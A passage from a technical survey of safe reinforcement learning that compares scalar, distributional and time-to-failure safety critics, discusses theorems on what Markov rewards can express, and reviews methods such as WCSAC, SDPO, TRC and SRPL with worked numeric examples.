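A low EMCC also doesn't mean that the agent ends up safe. After training on the same level, CPO's policy incurred a cost of 8.28 per episode, over the budget of 5, while WCSAC's incurred 0.01. TRPO-Lag, which combines a standard policy search method with a Lagrange multiplier, had an even lower EMCC of 0.19 in the last third. It had learned to drive straight through the cost region. Its final policy incurred a cost of 9 per episode, and nine consecutive steps with a cost out of 50 give an EMCC of only 0.18. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, since a low and steady EMCC with costs that stay above the budget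 means that the agent has settled on an unsafe policy.

EMCC is a measure for evaluators, and no agent in these experiments trained on it. A designer who wanted an agent to avoid long runs could change the cost signal itself, for example by assigning a cost of 1 to the first step of a run, 2 to the second and so on. Ten scattered steps would then cost 10, while ten in a row would cost 55. The agent's state would need to include the length of the current run, but the critic could still be an ordinary one that estimates expected cost.

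### A ledge and a patch of ice

A robot that is still exploring walks along a ledge ten steps long. Its random movements give it a 5% chance of falling off at each step, so it falls with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. A robot following a careful policy, with a 0.1% chance per step, would fall about 1% of the time from the same starting point. On a patch of ice elsewhere, any robot, however careful, has a 0.40 chance of sliding off an edge.

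For the exploring policy, the ledge and the ice have the same risk estimate, and it is correct for both, but the robot should learn different things from it. On the ledge, the robot can cut the risk to 1% by moving more carefully, and it should do so if the goal lies at the other end. With the ice, its only option is to go round. A filter that blocks both will keep the robot off the ledge permanently, and the robot may never collect the experience that would show the ledge to be safe.

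A cost distribution makes no difference here. A fall ends the episode, so by the Bernoulli argument the failure probability already determines the distribution. More generally, a cost distribution depends on the policy, just as an expected cost does. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) defines a "policy-conditioned cost distribution", which averages over the actions the policy would choose.

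The agent could distinguish the ledge from the ice if it also stored the risk under the safest available policy. The first estimate is 0.40 for both, but the second would be at most 0.01 for the ledge and 0.40 for the ice. RESPO similarly distinguishes states where even the safest policy would probably violate the constraint. Mani and colleagues instead train their model on the agent's experience with many policies, on the grounds that some states, such as the wrong lane of a two-lane road, are dangerous whichever policy the agent follows. Pooling policies works for the wrong lane but is less suited to the ledge. If half the data came from the exploring policy and half from the careful one, the pooled probability of falling would be about 0.21, which is too low for the exploring policy and too high for the careful one.

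### What a reward cannot specify

Theorems about the limits of scalars in reinforcement learning concern the reward signal that tells the agent what to do, not scalar critics. Their background is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The theorems mostly concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step.

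In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether such a reward can express any task a designer might have in mind. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

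For an example with the same structure as one of theirs, take a robot that circles a track past two hazards. The designer wants it to pass one hazard on the left and the other on the right, and doesn't mind which is which. The robot's state shows which hazard is ahead but not how it passed the last one. Write LR for the policy that goes left at the first hazard and right at the second, and V for the total reward a policy collects. If both sides take equally long, that total is just what the robot earns at one hazard plus what it earns at the other, so

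$$V(\text{LR}) + V(\text{RL}) = V(\text{LL}) + V(\text{RR})$$

The acceptable policies are LR and RL. They cannot both have higher returns than LL and RR, because the returns of LR and RL have the same sum as those of LL and RR. This is true for any choice of rewards, but a small change to the state removes the problem. If the state includes the side on which the robot last passed a hazard, the designer can reward switching sides.

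Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment, a deterministic reward, deterministic policies and a fixed discount, and they judge each policy by its value from the starting state. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in environments with about four states and three actions. Nearly every batch included some sets with no suitable reward, so under these assumptions the result is not limited to unusual cases. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, it may need different rewards in different environments.

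*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes reward as a language for stating preferences over policies. Its informal version of the theorem is that every finite environment has a task that reward cannot express. The original theorem is only that some environments have such a task. The stronger version can't be right, because an environment with a single action has only one policy, which leaves nothing to rank.

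The result closest to safe reinforcement learning comes from *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). They define a task as a ranking of all policies. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. This definition matters because if a task were just one deterministic policy that picks actions by the current state, some Markov reward would always make it optimal.

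Their example of a risk-sensitive task is a choice between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble with a 50% chance of 11 and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the certain 5. Economists model such caution with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the reward grows. If the utility is the square root of the reward, the certain reward has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66. The designer might try to build this caution into the reward by changing it so that each trajectory's total becomes the square root of the old total.

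Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible. Let G₁ and G₂ be the discounted totals that two Markov rewards give to a trajectory. If they rank all trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then

$$G_1(\xi) = b\,G_2(\xi) + a \quad \text{for every trajectory } \xi$$

for some constants a and b, with b positive. Rewriting the reward can stretch or shift the totals but never bend them. The reason is that a concave utility depends on what the agent already has. Going from 0 to 5 adds 2.24 to the square root, while going from 100 to 105 adds only about 0.25. A Markov reward has to pay the same amount for the same step in both cases.

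The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment rules out. Skalse and Abate point out an exception when only possible sequences count. In a tree-shaped environment, each state can be reached by only one path, so the final state determines the whole history and the reward can produce any transformation of the total. They think this exception is of little practical use, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward would not carry over to another one. But the exception does suggest a remedy, since adding history to the state makes an environment more like a tree.

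They also show that a constrained objective, in which one total must reach a threshold before the other counts, cannot be reduced to a single reward except in degenerate cases. Suppose that in the earlier example the direct route has a reward of 20 and a cost of 100, and the detour has a reward of 10 and no cost. If the average cost may not exceed 25, the best policy takes the direct route in one episode out of four. A single reward could instead subtract a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost. The direct route then scores higher if λ is below 0.1, and the detour does if λ is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1 both routes score 10 and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures far over the budget, so no value of λ singles out the best policy. Safe reinforcement learning keeps cost separate from reward, so it can express objectives that a single reward cannot.

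### Which preferences fit a reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what a designer's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to express them. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for rational choice under risk. Under the fifth, temporal γ-indifference, adding the same step to the start of two futures may change the gap between them only by scaling it by a discount factor for that step.

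An ordinary safety requirement can break the fifth condition. For example, a designer might care only whether an episode stays within a budget of 25 hazard steps, which makes futures with 0 and 25 hazard steps equally good. If one hazard step comes before each future, the totals become 1 and 26, and only the first is acceptable. This breaks the condition because the original difference in value was zero, and no scaling factor can make zero nonzero. The four classic axioms still hold, and Bowling and colleagues show that they are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. The same is true of the square-root utility, where the reward at each step would be the increase in the square root of the running total.

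CVaR is a harder case because it violates independence, one of the classic axioms. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a 10% chance of A is better than a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same for both. Suppose A always costs 10 and B has a 5% chance of costing 100. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 10 for A and 50 for B, so A is better. Now suppose the robot faces this choice in only 10% of episodes, and the rest cost nothing. A still has a CVaR of 10, but B now costs 100 in only 0.5% of episodes, so its CVaR is 0.005 × 100 / 0.1 = 5 and B is better. No reward, even one that depends on the whole history, can reproduce both rankings as expected totals.

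All of these results limit the goals a designer can specify through a reward whose expected sum the agent maximises. They do not limit what a critic can learn, and an agent need not choose its actions by expected total cost. They also do not show that a scalar critic is inadequate, since several of the examples can be fixed by changing the state, after which a single number per action is enough.

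### Which number, and what it takes to compute it

The best reply to the expressiveness objection is that every agent must compare actions to choose one, so it ends up ranking them by a single number anyway. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) takes uncertainty into account but outputs a single cautious probability, based on CVaR, of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. The agent uses this probability to filter actions, much as SQRL uses its failure probability. In *BCPPO*, several cost critics produce a mean prediction and a measure of their disagreement. The method converts the disagreement into a penalty and adds it to the cost side of the objective.

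A CVaR agent and an expected-cost agent both act on a scalar, but they differ in which scalar they use and what they must store to compute it. An agent can compute the expected cost at one state from the expected costs at the next states. For most other quantities, it needs extra information, which can be added to the critic's output or to the state.

With extra state, a scalar critic can bound CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula implies that, for any ν, the CVaR is at most ν plus 1/α times the expected cost beyond ν. If ν is 20 and the state includes a count of the agent's hazard steps so far, the cost beyond ν can be written as a per-step cost of 0 for each of the first 20 hazard steps and 1 for each one after that. This per-step cost depends only on the current state, so an ordinary scalar critic can learn its expected total. If that total is 0.3 at the start of an episode,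 the CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 20 + 0.3/0.1 = 23. This bound shows that the policy is tail-safe for a budget of 25 without requiring a learned distribution. To get the exact CVaR, the designer still has to search for the best ν.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this idea to objectives that depend on the whole distribution of total reward. For many of these objectives, no policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. The paper adds a quantity called stock to the state. Without discounting, stock is a starting value plus the reward collected so far. For many of the objectives, including CVaR with a suitable starting value, some policy that depends only on the current state and stock is then optimal.

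Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to turn such objectives into an ordinary reward on a state enlarged with stock, which supports the case for a scalar critic. But they also prove that the classic methods cannot optimise some objectives even with stock, while methods that carry a full distribution can. Their own agent combines a distributional critic with stock in the state. In the video game Pong, they trained one such agent that could finish with a range of scores on request.

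Extra state helps only if it records the right thing, so the designer has to know in advance which difference between futures matters. A running total of cost is enough for CVaR, but it can't be used to detect ten hazard steps in a row, which requires a counter for the current run, or to predict how soon a failure will come. A distributional critic lets the designer postpone part of this choice, because the same learned distribution gives the mean, the CVaR at any α and the probability of exceeding any budget. However, it describes only the total cost under a particular policy.

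## The case for learning the distribution of future cost

A distributional critic learns the whole spread of future cost from the same recorded steps that teach an ordinary safety critic the mean. The rule behind it is the distributional Bellman equation, which Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give for reward. For cost it reads

$$Z_C(s,a) \overset{D}{=} c + \gamma\, Z_C(s',a')$$

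Here Z_C(s,a) is the random total cost still to come when the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The D above the equals sign means the two sides have the same probability distribution. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation for expected cost.

The right-hand side scales the cost distribution at each possible next state by γ, shifts it by c, and mixes the results, weighted by the probability of each next state. In the corner example, the robot skids into the hazard with probability 0.1, which costs 1 immediately and 4 more on average. Suppose the later cost is either 2 or 6, with equal probability. With γ = 1, the total cost of a skid is then 3 or 7. Including the clean passes, the total is 0 with probability 0.9, 3 with probability 0.05 and 7 with probability 0.05. The mean is still 0.5, but the distribution also gives a CVaR of 5 at α = 0.1 and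 a 5% chance of more than five hazard steps.

### Bins, quantiles and Gaussians

A neural network has a limited number of outputs, so the designer has to choose a finite description of the distribution.

One option is to predict a probability for each cost value, or bin, on a fixed grid. After the shift and the shrinking, costs usually fall between grid points, and the algorithm splits their probability between the two neighbours. If the grid points are 5 apart, a cost of 7 puts 60% of its probability on 5 and 40% on 10. This keeps the mean at 7 but spreads the distribution out a little at every update. The designer must also fix the top of the grid in advance. In a 1,000-step episode with a cost of at most 1 per step, the undiscounted total cannot exceed 1,000, but 51 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1,000 are 20 apart, which is 80% of a cost budget of 25.

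Quantiles avoid the grid. The critic fixes the probabilities and predicts the costs that go with them, for example the cost that 90% of outcomes do not exceed. It learns the quantile at fraction u by minimising the quantile regression loss

$$\ell_u(\delta) = \begin{cases} u\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0 \\ (1-u)\,|\delta| & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

where δ is the target minus the estimate. At u = 0.9, an estimate that is one unit too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and one that is one unit too high adds only 0.1. This pushes the estimate up until few targets lie above it. To see where it stops, let F be the fraction of targets below the estimate. Raising the estimate slightly saves u(1 − F) per unit and adds (1 − u)F, and these balance when F = u. In training, the targets are c plus γ times the quantiles that the critic predicts at the next state. The update is only approximate,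 because the quantiles at one state do not follow exactly from a finite set of quantiles at the next.

The cheapest description is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which needs only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Its CVaR has a simple formula:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the corresponding cumulative distribution function. The fraction depends only on α and is about 1.755 when α = 0.1.

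### What each description makes of a rare cost

In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the cost is 100 in 10% of episodes and zero otherwise. The mean is 10 and the variance is 0.1 × 100² − 10² = 900, so the standard deviation is 30. The Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 10 + 1.755 × 30 ≈ 62.6, but the true value is 100. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation also puts 37% of its probability on negative costs, which are impossible.

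This example is the worst case for the formula. For any distribution, the CVaR is at most μ + σ√((1 − α)/α), which is μ + 3σ at α = 0.1 and exactly 100 in this example. A designer who stores only the mean and variance could avoid ever underestimating the CVaR by using 3 instead of 1.755, but would then reject many policies whose tail risk is acceptable.

The Gaussian formula can err in either direction. If a cost is either zero or some large amount, the formula underestimates the CVaR at α = 0.1 when the large amount has a probability between about 3.7% and 24.5%, and overestimates it outside that range.

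Quantiles have a different weakness. With N evenly spaced quantiles, each normally stands for the middle of its share of the outcomes, so the highest one is at the fraction 1 − 1/(2N). To place even one quantile inside a 1% tail, the critic needs

$$1 - \frac{1}{2N} > 0.99, \quad \text{so} \quad N > 50$$

With 32 quantiles, the highest is at 0.984, so the critic cannot represent a 1% tail. With 51, one quantile falls in the tail but represents almost 2% of outcomes, so the critic nearly doubles the probability of the rare cost. With 100, the quantile in the tail has the correct weight of 1%, but showing how costs vary within the tail takes several hundred.

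The table compares the descriptions for three policies, assuming the critic has learned its numbers perfectly. Each quantile estimate is the average of the top four of 32 quantiles or the top ten of 100.

| Cost of an episode | Mean | True CVaR, α = 0.1 | Gaussian | 32 quantiles | 100 quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 62.6 | 75 | 100 |
| 500 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 5 | 50 | 92.3 | 0 | 50 |
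| 20 in half of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 20 | 27.5 | 20 | 20 |

For the second policy, all 32 quantiles are 0, so the mean they imply is also 0, whereas a scalar critic would have learned the correct mean of 5. The problem eases as the danger approaches, because a cost with a 1% probability at the start of an episode may have a 30% probability just before the corner.

### WCSAC with a Gaussian critic

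Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) applied the Gaussian to safe reinforcement learning. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) motivate the method with the example of a robot that can move or stay still at each of two time steps. Each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the budget is 1.95. A policy that moves 90% of the time has an expected cost of 1.8, which is within the budget, but it exceeds the budget in the 81% of episodes where it moves twice. Limiting CVaR at α = 0.1 to 1.95 would keep the probability of exceeding the budget below 10%.

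The starting point is soft actor-critic, or SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages the policy to keep some randomness. SAC-Lagrangian adds a scalar safety critic and a Lagrange multiplier. WCSAC keeps all this and adds a second network for the variance of future cost. Its Bellman equation comes from squaring both sides of the distributional equation and averaging:

$$V(s,a) = c^2 - Q_C(s,a)^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q_C(s',a')] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s',a') + Q_C(s',a')^2\right]$$

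Yang and colleagues take this recursion from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019). When the immediate cost c is fixed, it simplifies to

$$V(s,a) = \gamma^2\left(\mathbb{E}[V(s',a')] + \text{Var}[Q_C(s',a')]\right)$$

So the variance has two parts: the uncertainty that remains at the next state, and the uncertainty about which next state the robot will reach. In the 90/10 example, suppose a single action decides whether the future cost is 100 or 0. No uncertainty remains afterwards, so the whole variance of 900 comes from the second part.

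The Gaussian formula converts the mean and variance into an estimated CVaR for each state and action, written Γ(s,a). The policy then maximises Q_R − λΓ plus the bonus for randomness, where Q_R is the expected future reward. The multiplier λ rises when the average of Γ over stored states is above the budget and falls when it is below. Because the critic discounts future costs, Yang and colleagues convert the budget to the same discounted scale. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000-step episodes, a budget of 15 hazard steps becomes about 1.5, assuming costs arrive evenly.

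The first experiments used a Safety Gym robot in two settings, one with a fixed hazard and goal and one with a new layout in every episode. The cost budget was 15. Yang and colleagues trained WCSAC at α = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and compared it with SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, using three random seeds. They then ran each final policy in the fixed layout for 300 episodes.

SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 14.3, just within the budget, but the worst 10% of its episodes had a mean cost of 141.8. Those episodes account for nearly all of the overall mean, so SAC-Lagrangian had learned a policy very close to the 90/10 policy. WCSAC trained at α = 0.1 had a mean cost of 1.4 overall and 14.3 in its worst 10% of episodes, also within the budget, so it was tail-safe. WCSAC's reward was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for SAC-Lagrangian, 0.97 for SAC without a cost limit and −20.1 for random actions.

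The result for α = 0.9 is harder to explain. A limit of 15 on this CVaR allows any policy with a mean cost of up to 13.5, so it is hardly stricter than a limit on the mean. Yet this agent had a mean cost of 4.2 and earned more reward than SAC-Lagrangian. SAC-Lagrangian had apparently learned a policy that was poor by any standard, and with three seeds, some of the difference may be due to chance.

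### WCSAC with quantiles

*Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) replaced the Gaussian with an implicit quantile network, which takes the fraction u as an extra input and returns the cost at that quantile. The designer therefore does not have to fix a set of quantiles in advance. To estimate CVaR at α = 0.1, the agent draws random values of u between 0.9 and 1 and averages the resulting costs. On average, a tenth of these draws fall in the worst 1% of outcomes, so a 1% tail is much easier to detect than with evenly spaced quantiles. The network still has to learn the right cost in that tail, and an event that happens in one episode out of a hundred provides little data.

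*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the work, compares the Gaussian and quantile critics, first on a toy problem in which an agency sends spies on missions. Bolder missions bring in more information, which is the reward, and leave more traces, which are the cost. In one variant, each spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is a sum of many independent amounts and its distribution is close to Gaussian. In the other, the agency retires spies who have gathered too little after five missions, which gives the distribution two peaks. With α = 0.1, both critics kept CVaR within the budget in the first variant, but only the quantile critic did so in the second. There, the Gaussian agent was safe only when α was 0.7 or more.

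The harder tests were two Safety Gym tasks with a cost budget of 25 and ten random seeds. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to a goal past several hazards. In CarButton, a car has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving objects. The table gives the final policies' average reward, average cost, and average cost over the worst half of episodes (CVaR at α = 0.5). PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from data collected by its current policy.

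| Agent | PointGoal: reward | Mean cost | Worst half | CarButton: reward | Mean cost | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.8 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 35.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| WCSAC, Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| WCSAC, quantiles, α = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
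| WCSAC, quantiles, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Only the quantile agent trained at α = 0.5 kept the worst half of its outcomes within the budget on both tasks. Staying within the budget on CarButton reduced its reward to about 3% of SAC's. The tests also provide no evidence about safety in the worst 10% of outcomes, because no agent on the two tasks trained with α below 0.5.

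At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean, so the quantile agent in the fifth row has the same objective as SAC-Lagrangian. But its mean cost on PointGoal was 23.4, compared with 40.4 for SAC-Lagrangian. The quantile critic therefore lowered cost even when the objective gave no extra weight to the tail, perhaps because predicting many quantiles trains the network better. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no distributional critic, had about the same cost on PointGoal as the quantile agent and earned more reward.

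Yang and colleagues attribute the Gaussian agent's failure to its multiplier, which soon settled at a small value because the critic wrongly rated the policy as safe. But the multiplier in SAC-Lagrangian, whose cost estimate uses only the mean, also soon settled at a small value. The Gaussian shape therefore can't fully explain the failure, and the learned mean must also have been too low.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* criticises WCSAC for this dependence on the critic. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and violations follow. The paper proposes keeping a distributional critic for choosing actions but updating λ from the CVaR of the costs in completed episodes.

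### Safe Distributional RL: a barrier for any risk measure

Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, want a method that accepts almost any definition of risk. The designer picks a function ρ of the cost distribution, such as its mean, its variance, its CVaR or the probability of reaching a bad state, and the only requirement is that the algorithm can differentiate it. The method, SDPO, learns the distribution with an implicit quantile network and replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a logarithmic barrier. For one constraint, it maximises

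$$J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\ln\bigl(d - \rho(Z_C)\bigr)$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the risk ρ approaches the budget d, and its slope gives the risk a weight of 1/(η(d − ρ)). With η = 20, this weight is 0.005 when the risk is 10 below the budget and 0.5 when it is 0.1 below. Because the logarithm is undefined beyond the budget, training must begin with a safe policy. Zhang and Weng suggest starting with a robot that stands still or an investor who holds only cash.

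Using the barrier instead of the exact constraint provably lowers the training objective by at most 1/η per constraint, or 0.05 for η = 20. This bound applies to lost reward, not to cost, and it holds only if the algorithm finds the exact optimum, which training with neural networks does not ensure.

In randomly generated environments with 1,000 states, SDPO met a limit on CVaR and a limit on variance, and converged faster than Lagrangian methods. Those baselines had no critic, so the comparison does not isolate the value of learning a distribution. The comparison with IPO is a better test because IPO uses the same barrier with ordinary critics. Across the Safety Gym tasks, SDPO learned faster than IPO, earned more reward, or both. The constraint in those tasks was on expected cost, so the gain again came from better learning and not from control of the tail. Zhang and Weng also limited CVaR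 in a simulated portfolio of nine US stocks over 2019, where the constrained agents eventually made more profit than the unconstrained one. This result is weak evidence because the simulation covered only one year and left out transaction costs.

SDPO's CVaR constraint can understate tail risk when the layout changes between episodes, because it computes the CVaR for each starting state and then averages the results. An evaluator who draws a new layout for every episode needs the CVaR over all episodes together, and the average of the separate CVaRs is never above that. Zhang and Weng call the averaging cautious because its result is never below a different quantity, the CVaR of the averaged cost. Suppose the cost is always 0 in nine layouts out of ten and always 100 in the tenth. The separate CVaRs then average 10, but the CVaR over all episodes at α = 0.1 is 100. WCSAC's multiplier has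 the same problem, because it also compares the budget with an average of the CVaRs at separate states. Both methods could therefore accept a policy with an unsafe tail even if their critics were exact.

### Trust-region CVaR

Trust-region CVaR, or *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023), avoids this problem by estimating the mean and the mean square of the discounted cost over all starting states before applying the Gaussian formula. In the example with ten layouts, the mean is 10 and the mean square is 1,000, which gives a standard deviation of 30 and a CVaR of 62.6. This estimate is still too low, but it now reflects the difference between layouts.

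Kim and Oh object to Lagrange multipliers because they oscillate and can make training unstable. TRC instead solves a small constrained problem at each update, looking for the policy with the most reward among those close to the current one (the trust region), subject to a limit on its estimated CVaR. This CVaR is hard to estimate because the new policy has not yet collected any data. A mean is easy to estimate from existing data by giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often. The mean square is also a mean, so the same method gives both of the numbers used in the Gaussian formula.

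The paper proves that the new policy's CVaR is at most this estimate plus a term that grows with the distance between the two policies. Both the estimate and the bound assume that the total cost is Gaussian. The practical algorithm drops the extra term, which would force very small updates, and approximates the CVaR constraint by a linear one. The theorem therefore motivates TRC but does not guarantee its behavior in practice. If no nearby policy appears to satisfy the constraint, the algorithm ignores reward and only reduces CVaR.

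Kim and Oh tested TRC on navigation with several simulated robots and with a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, after training in simulation. They report 1.93 times the performance of other safe methods, with the constraints satisfied in every experiment. But if the training and the test both compute CVaR from the Gaussian formula, the cost distribution may have a larger tail than the formula implies, even when the constraint is satisfied.

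TRC learns slowly because it can use only fresh data. In a follow-up, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, Kim and Oh (2023) adapt it to use stored experience. Old data come from old policies, so the estimates get worse as the current policy moves away from those policies, and the new version permits smaller updates as that gap grows. They report that their method had the fewest total violations of those compared. They also report that when a WCSAC agent breaks the constraint badly at the start, the multiplier grows so large that the final policy is overly cautious, which is the opposite of the failure that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* describes.

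Real robots often face several limits at once, for example on collisions, energy use and loss of balance. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* extends the approach to this case. It mainly adds a way to combine the constraints' gradients when no nearby policy can satisfy every constraint.

### Beyond CVaR

CVaR ignores everything below the tail, and some designers may want every cost to count, with large ones counting more. Tetteh and Fleming cite Lee and colleagues (2025) for an extension of risk-aware objectives to optimized certainty equivalents, a family that includes CVaR. For a cost C, a member of the family has the form

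$$\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \mathbb{E}\bigl[g(C-\nu)\bigr]\right\}$$

The designer chooses the function g, which sets how heavily to weigh costs above and below ν. If g(x) is x⁺/α, the formula is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression for CVaR. If g(x) is x, the result is the mean. With g(x) = (e^{βx} − 1)/β, it becomes the entropic risk,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta C}\right]$$

which gives large costs exponentially more weight. For the 90/10 policy, the entropic risk is about 16 at β = 0.01 and about 55 at β = 0.05. The parameter β sets the degree of caution, as α does for CVaR, but it is harder to interpret than "the worst 10%". Once ν is fixed, every member of the family is an ordinary expectation, so the argument that extra state can replace a learned distribution applies here too.

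### One distribution for many risk levels

Supporters of learning a distribution argue mainly that it can be used with many attitudes to risk. Théate and Ernst keep the distributional critic and change only how the algorithm chooses actions, using a weighted average of the mean and a tail measure such as CVaR. In terms of cost, the 90/10 route scores 10 with all the weight on the mean, 100 with all of it on CVaR, and 55 with equal weights. Théate and Ernst also consider this approach more interpretable, because a designer can see which part of the score ruled an action out.

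The advantage is limited because the learned distribution describes only the current policy. If the agent starts choosing actions by a different α, it will also act differently later in the episode, and the distribution changes. Théate and Ernst's algorithm computes its training target on the assumption that the next action follows the chosen weighting. Yang and colleagues likewise trained a separate WCSAC agent for each risk level. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* addresses this by giving α to both the policy and the critic as an input during training, so a user can set the level of caution afterwards.

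The memory and computation needed to learn a distribution depend on how the critic represents it. The Gaussian version of WCSAC needs a second network, but Yang and colleagues say that each network can be smaller, so the total number of parameters does not grow. Quantile critics need more computation per recorded step because the loss compares every predicted quantile with every target quantile. Zhang and Weng used 128 of each, or 16,384 comparisons per step. They give no running times, but the slowdown may be much smaller than this count suggests because a computer can do the comparisons in parallel.

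Distributions also add settings to tune. The quantile version of WCSAC requires choosing how many quantiles to predict, how many to use as targets, and how many to average for CVaR. Yang and colleagues also usually gave λ a higher learning rate than the networks, with a wider gap on harder tasks. SDPO needs a barrier strength η for each constraint, and Zhang and Weng used values between 20 and 60 in different experiments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that WCSAC cannot ensure safety during training. Zhang and Weng claim that SDPO can, but its barrier acts on the critic's estimate of risk, so the protection depends on how accurate that estimate is.

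## The case for predicting when failure will happen

A cost distribution describes how large the total future cost may be, but not when it will occur. Mani and colleagues' framework, Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning (SRPL), instead trains a network to predict how many steps remain before the next unsafe state, and gives the policy the whole forecast as extra input. They propose this as an alternative to the simple scalar used in SQRL and CSC, which they say "lacks the expressiveness" needed.

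### Why agents become too cautious

SRPL is mainly a response to excessive caution. An agent that fails often early in training may learn low values for almost every state, then explore too little to collect the data that would correct them. Mani and colleagues borrow the term "primacy bias" for this lasting effect of early experience. To demonstrate it, they trained CPO to turn a pen in a simulated hand under lower and lower cost limits. At a limit of 0.01, the agent learned not to move the hand at all. Resetting the agent during training is a known remedy, but in their test it led to many more failures.

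The motivating example for SRPL is a small grid world in which an agent has to cross an island to reach a goal. Entering the water brings a penalty and ends the episode, and only the goal gives a reward. The agent sees an image of the whole grid, and each episode uses one of four maps at random. A standard agent (DQN, which learns a value for each action) learned low values everywhere and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit. A second agent also received its distance from the nearest water, counted in moves. It learned low values near water and high values away from it, explored more of the island and reached the goal.

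The extra input in this experiment was a single number, which the agent could in principle have worked out from the image. The result shows that a good safety feature can make learning easier even when it adds no information, but not that the feature has to be a distribution.

### How the steps-to-cost model works

Most tasks don't provide the distance to danger, so SRPL learns to forecast it from past episodes. When an episode ends, the algorithm labels each recorded state with the number of steps until the next unsafe one. If the robot enters a hazard at step 30, the state at step 20 gets the label 10. Labels cannot exceed a fixed safety horizon H, and a state gets the label H if the episode contains no failure. Mani and colleagues use a horizon of 80 steps in Safety Gym and 40 elsewhere. They group the steps into bins of four, which gives 20 and 10 bins respectively.

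The steps-to-cost model is a small neural network that takes a state s and produces a score $z_i$ for each bin. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i(s) = \frac{e^{z_i(s)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(s)}}$$

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct bin y:

$$L = -\ln p_y(s)$$

The loss is 0.69 if the model assigned the correct bin a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it assigned a probability of 0.1. Suppose the robot has visited the same state ten times. A hazard followed within four steps on three visits, after five to eight steps on two, and not at all on the other five. The loss over these visits is lowest when the model predicts the observed frequencies of the three outcomes, which are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

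Predicting the time to failure from recorded episodes is ordinary supervised learning. It uses no Bellman equation, so the model is never trained on its own estimate at the next state, and errors cannot spread that way. However, some of those episodes must have reached failure.

Those episodes come from many versions of the policy. Data from the current policy alone would cover too few states, while very old data would describe behaviour the agent has abandoned. Mani and colleagues therefore store recent episodes and discard the oldest when the store is full. They also keep the forecast from changing too quickly while the policy learns to use it, so for algorithms that update the policy at every step, they update the forecast much less often.

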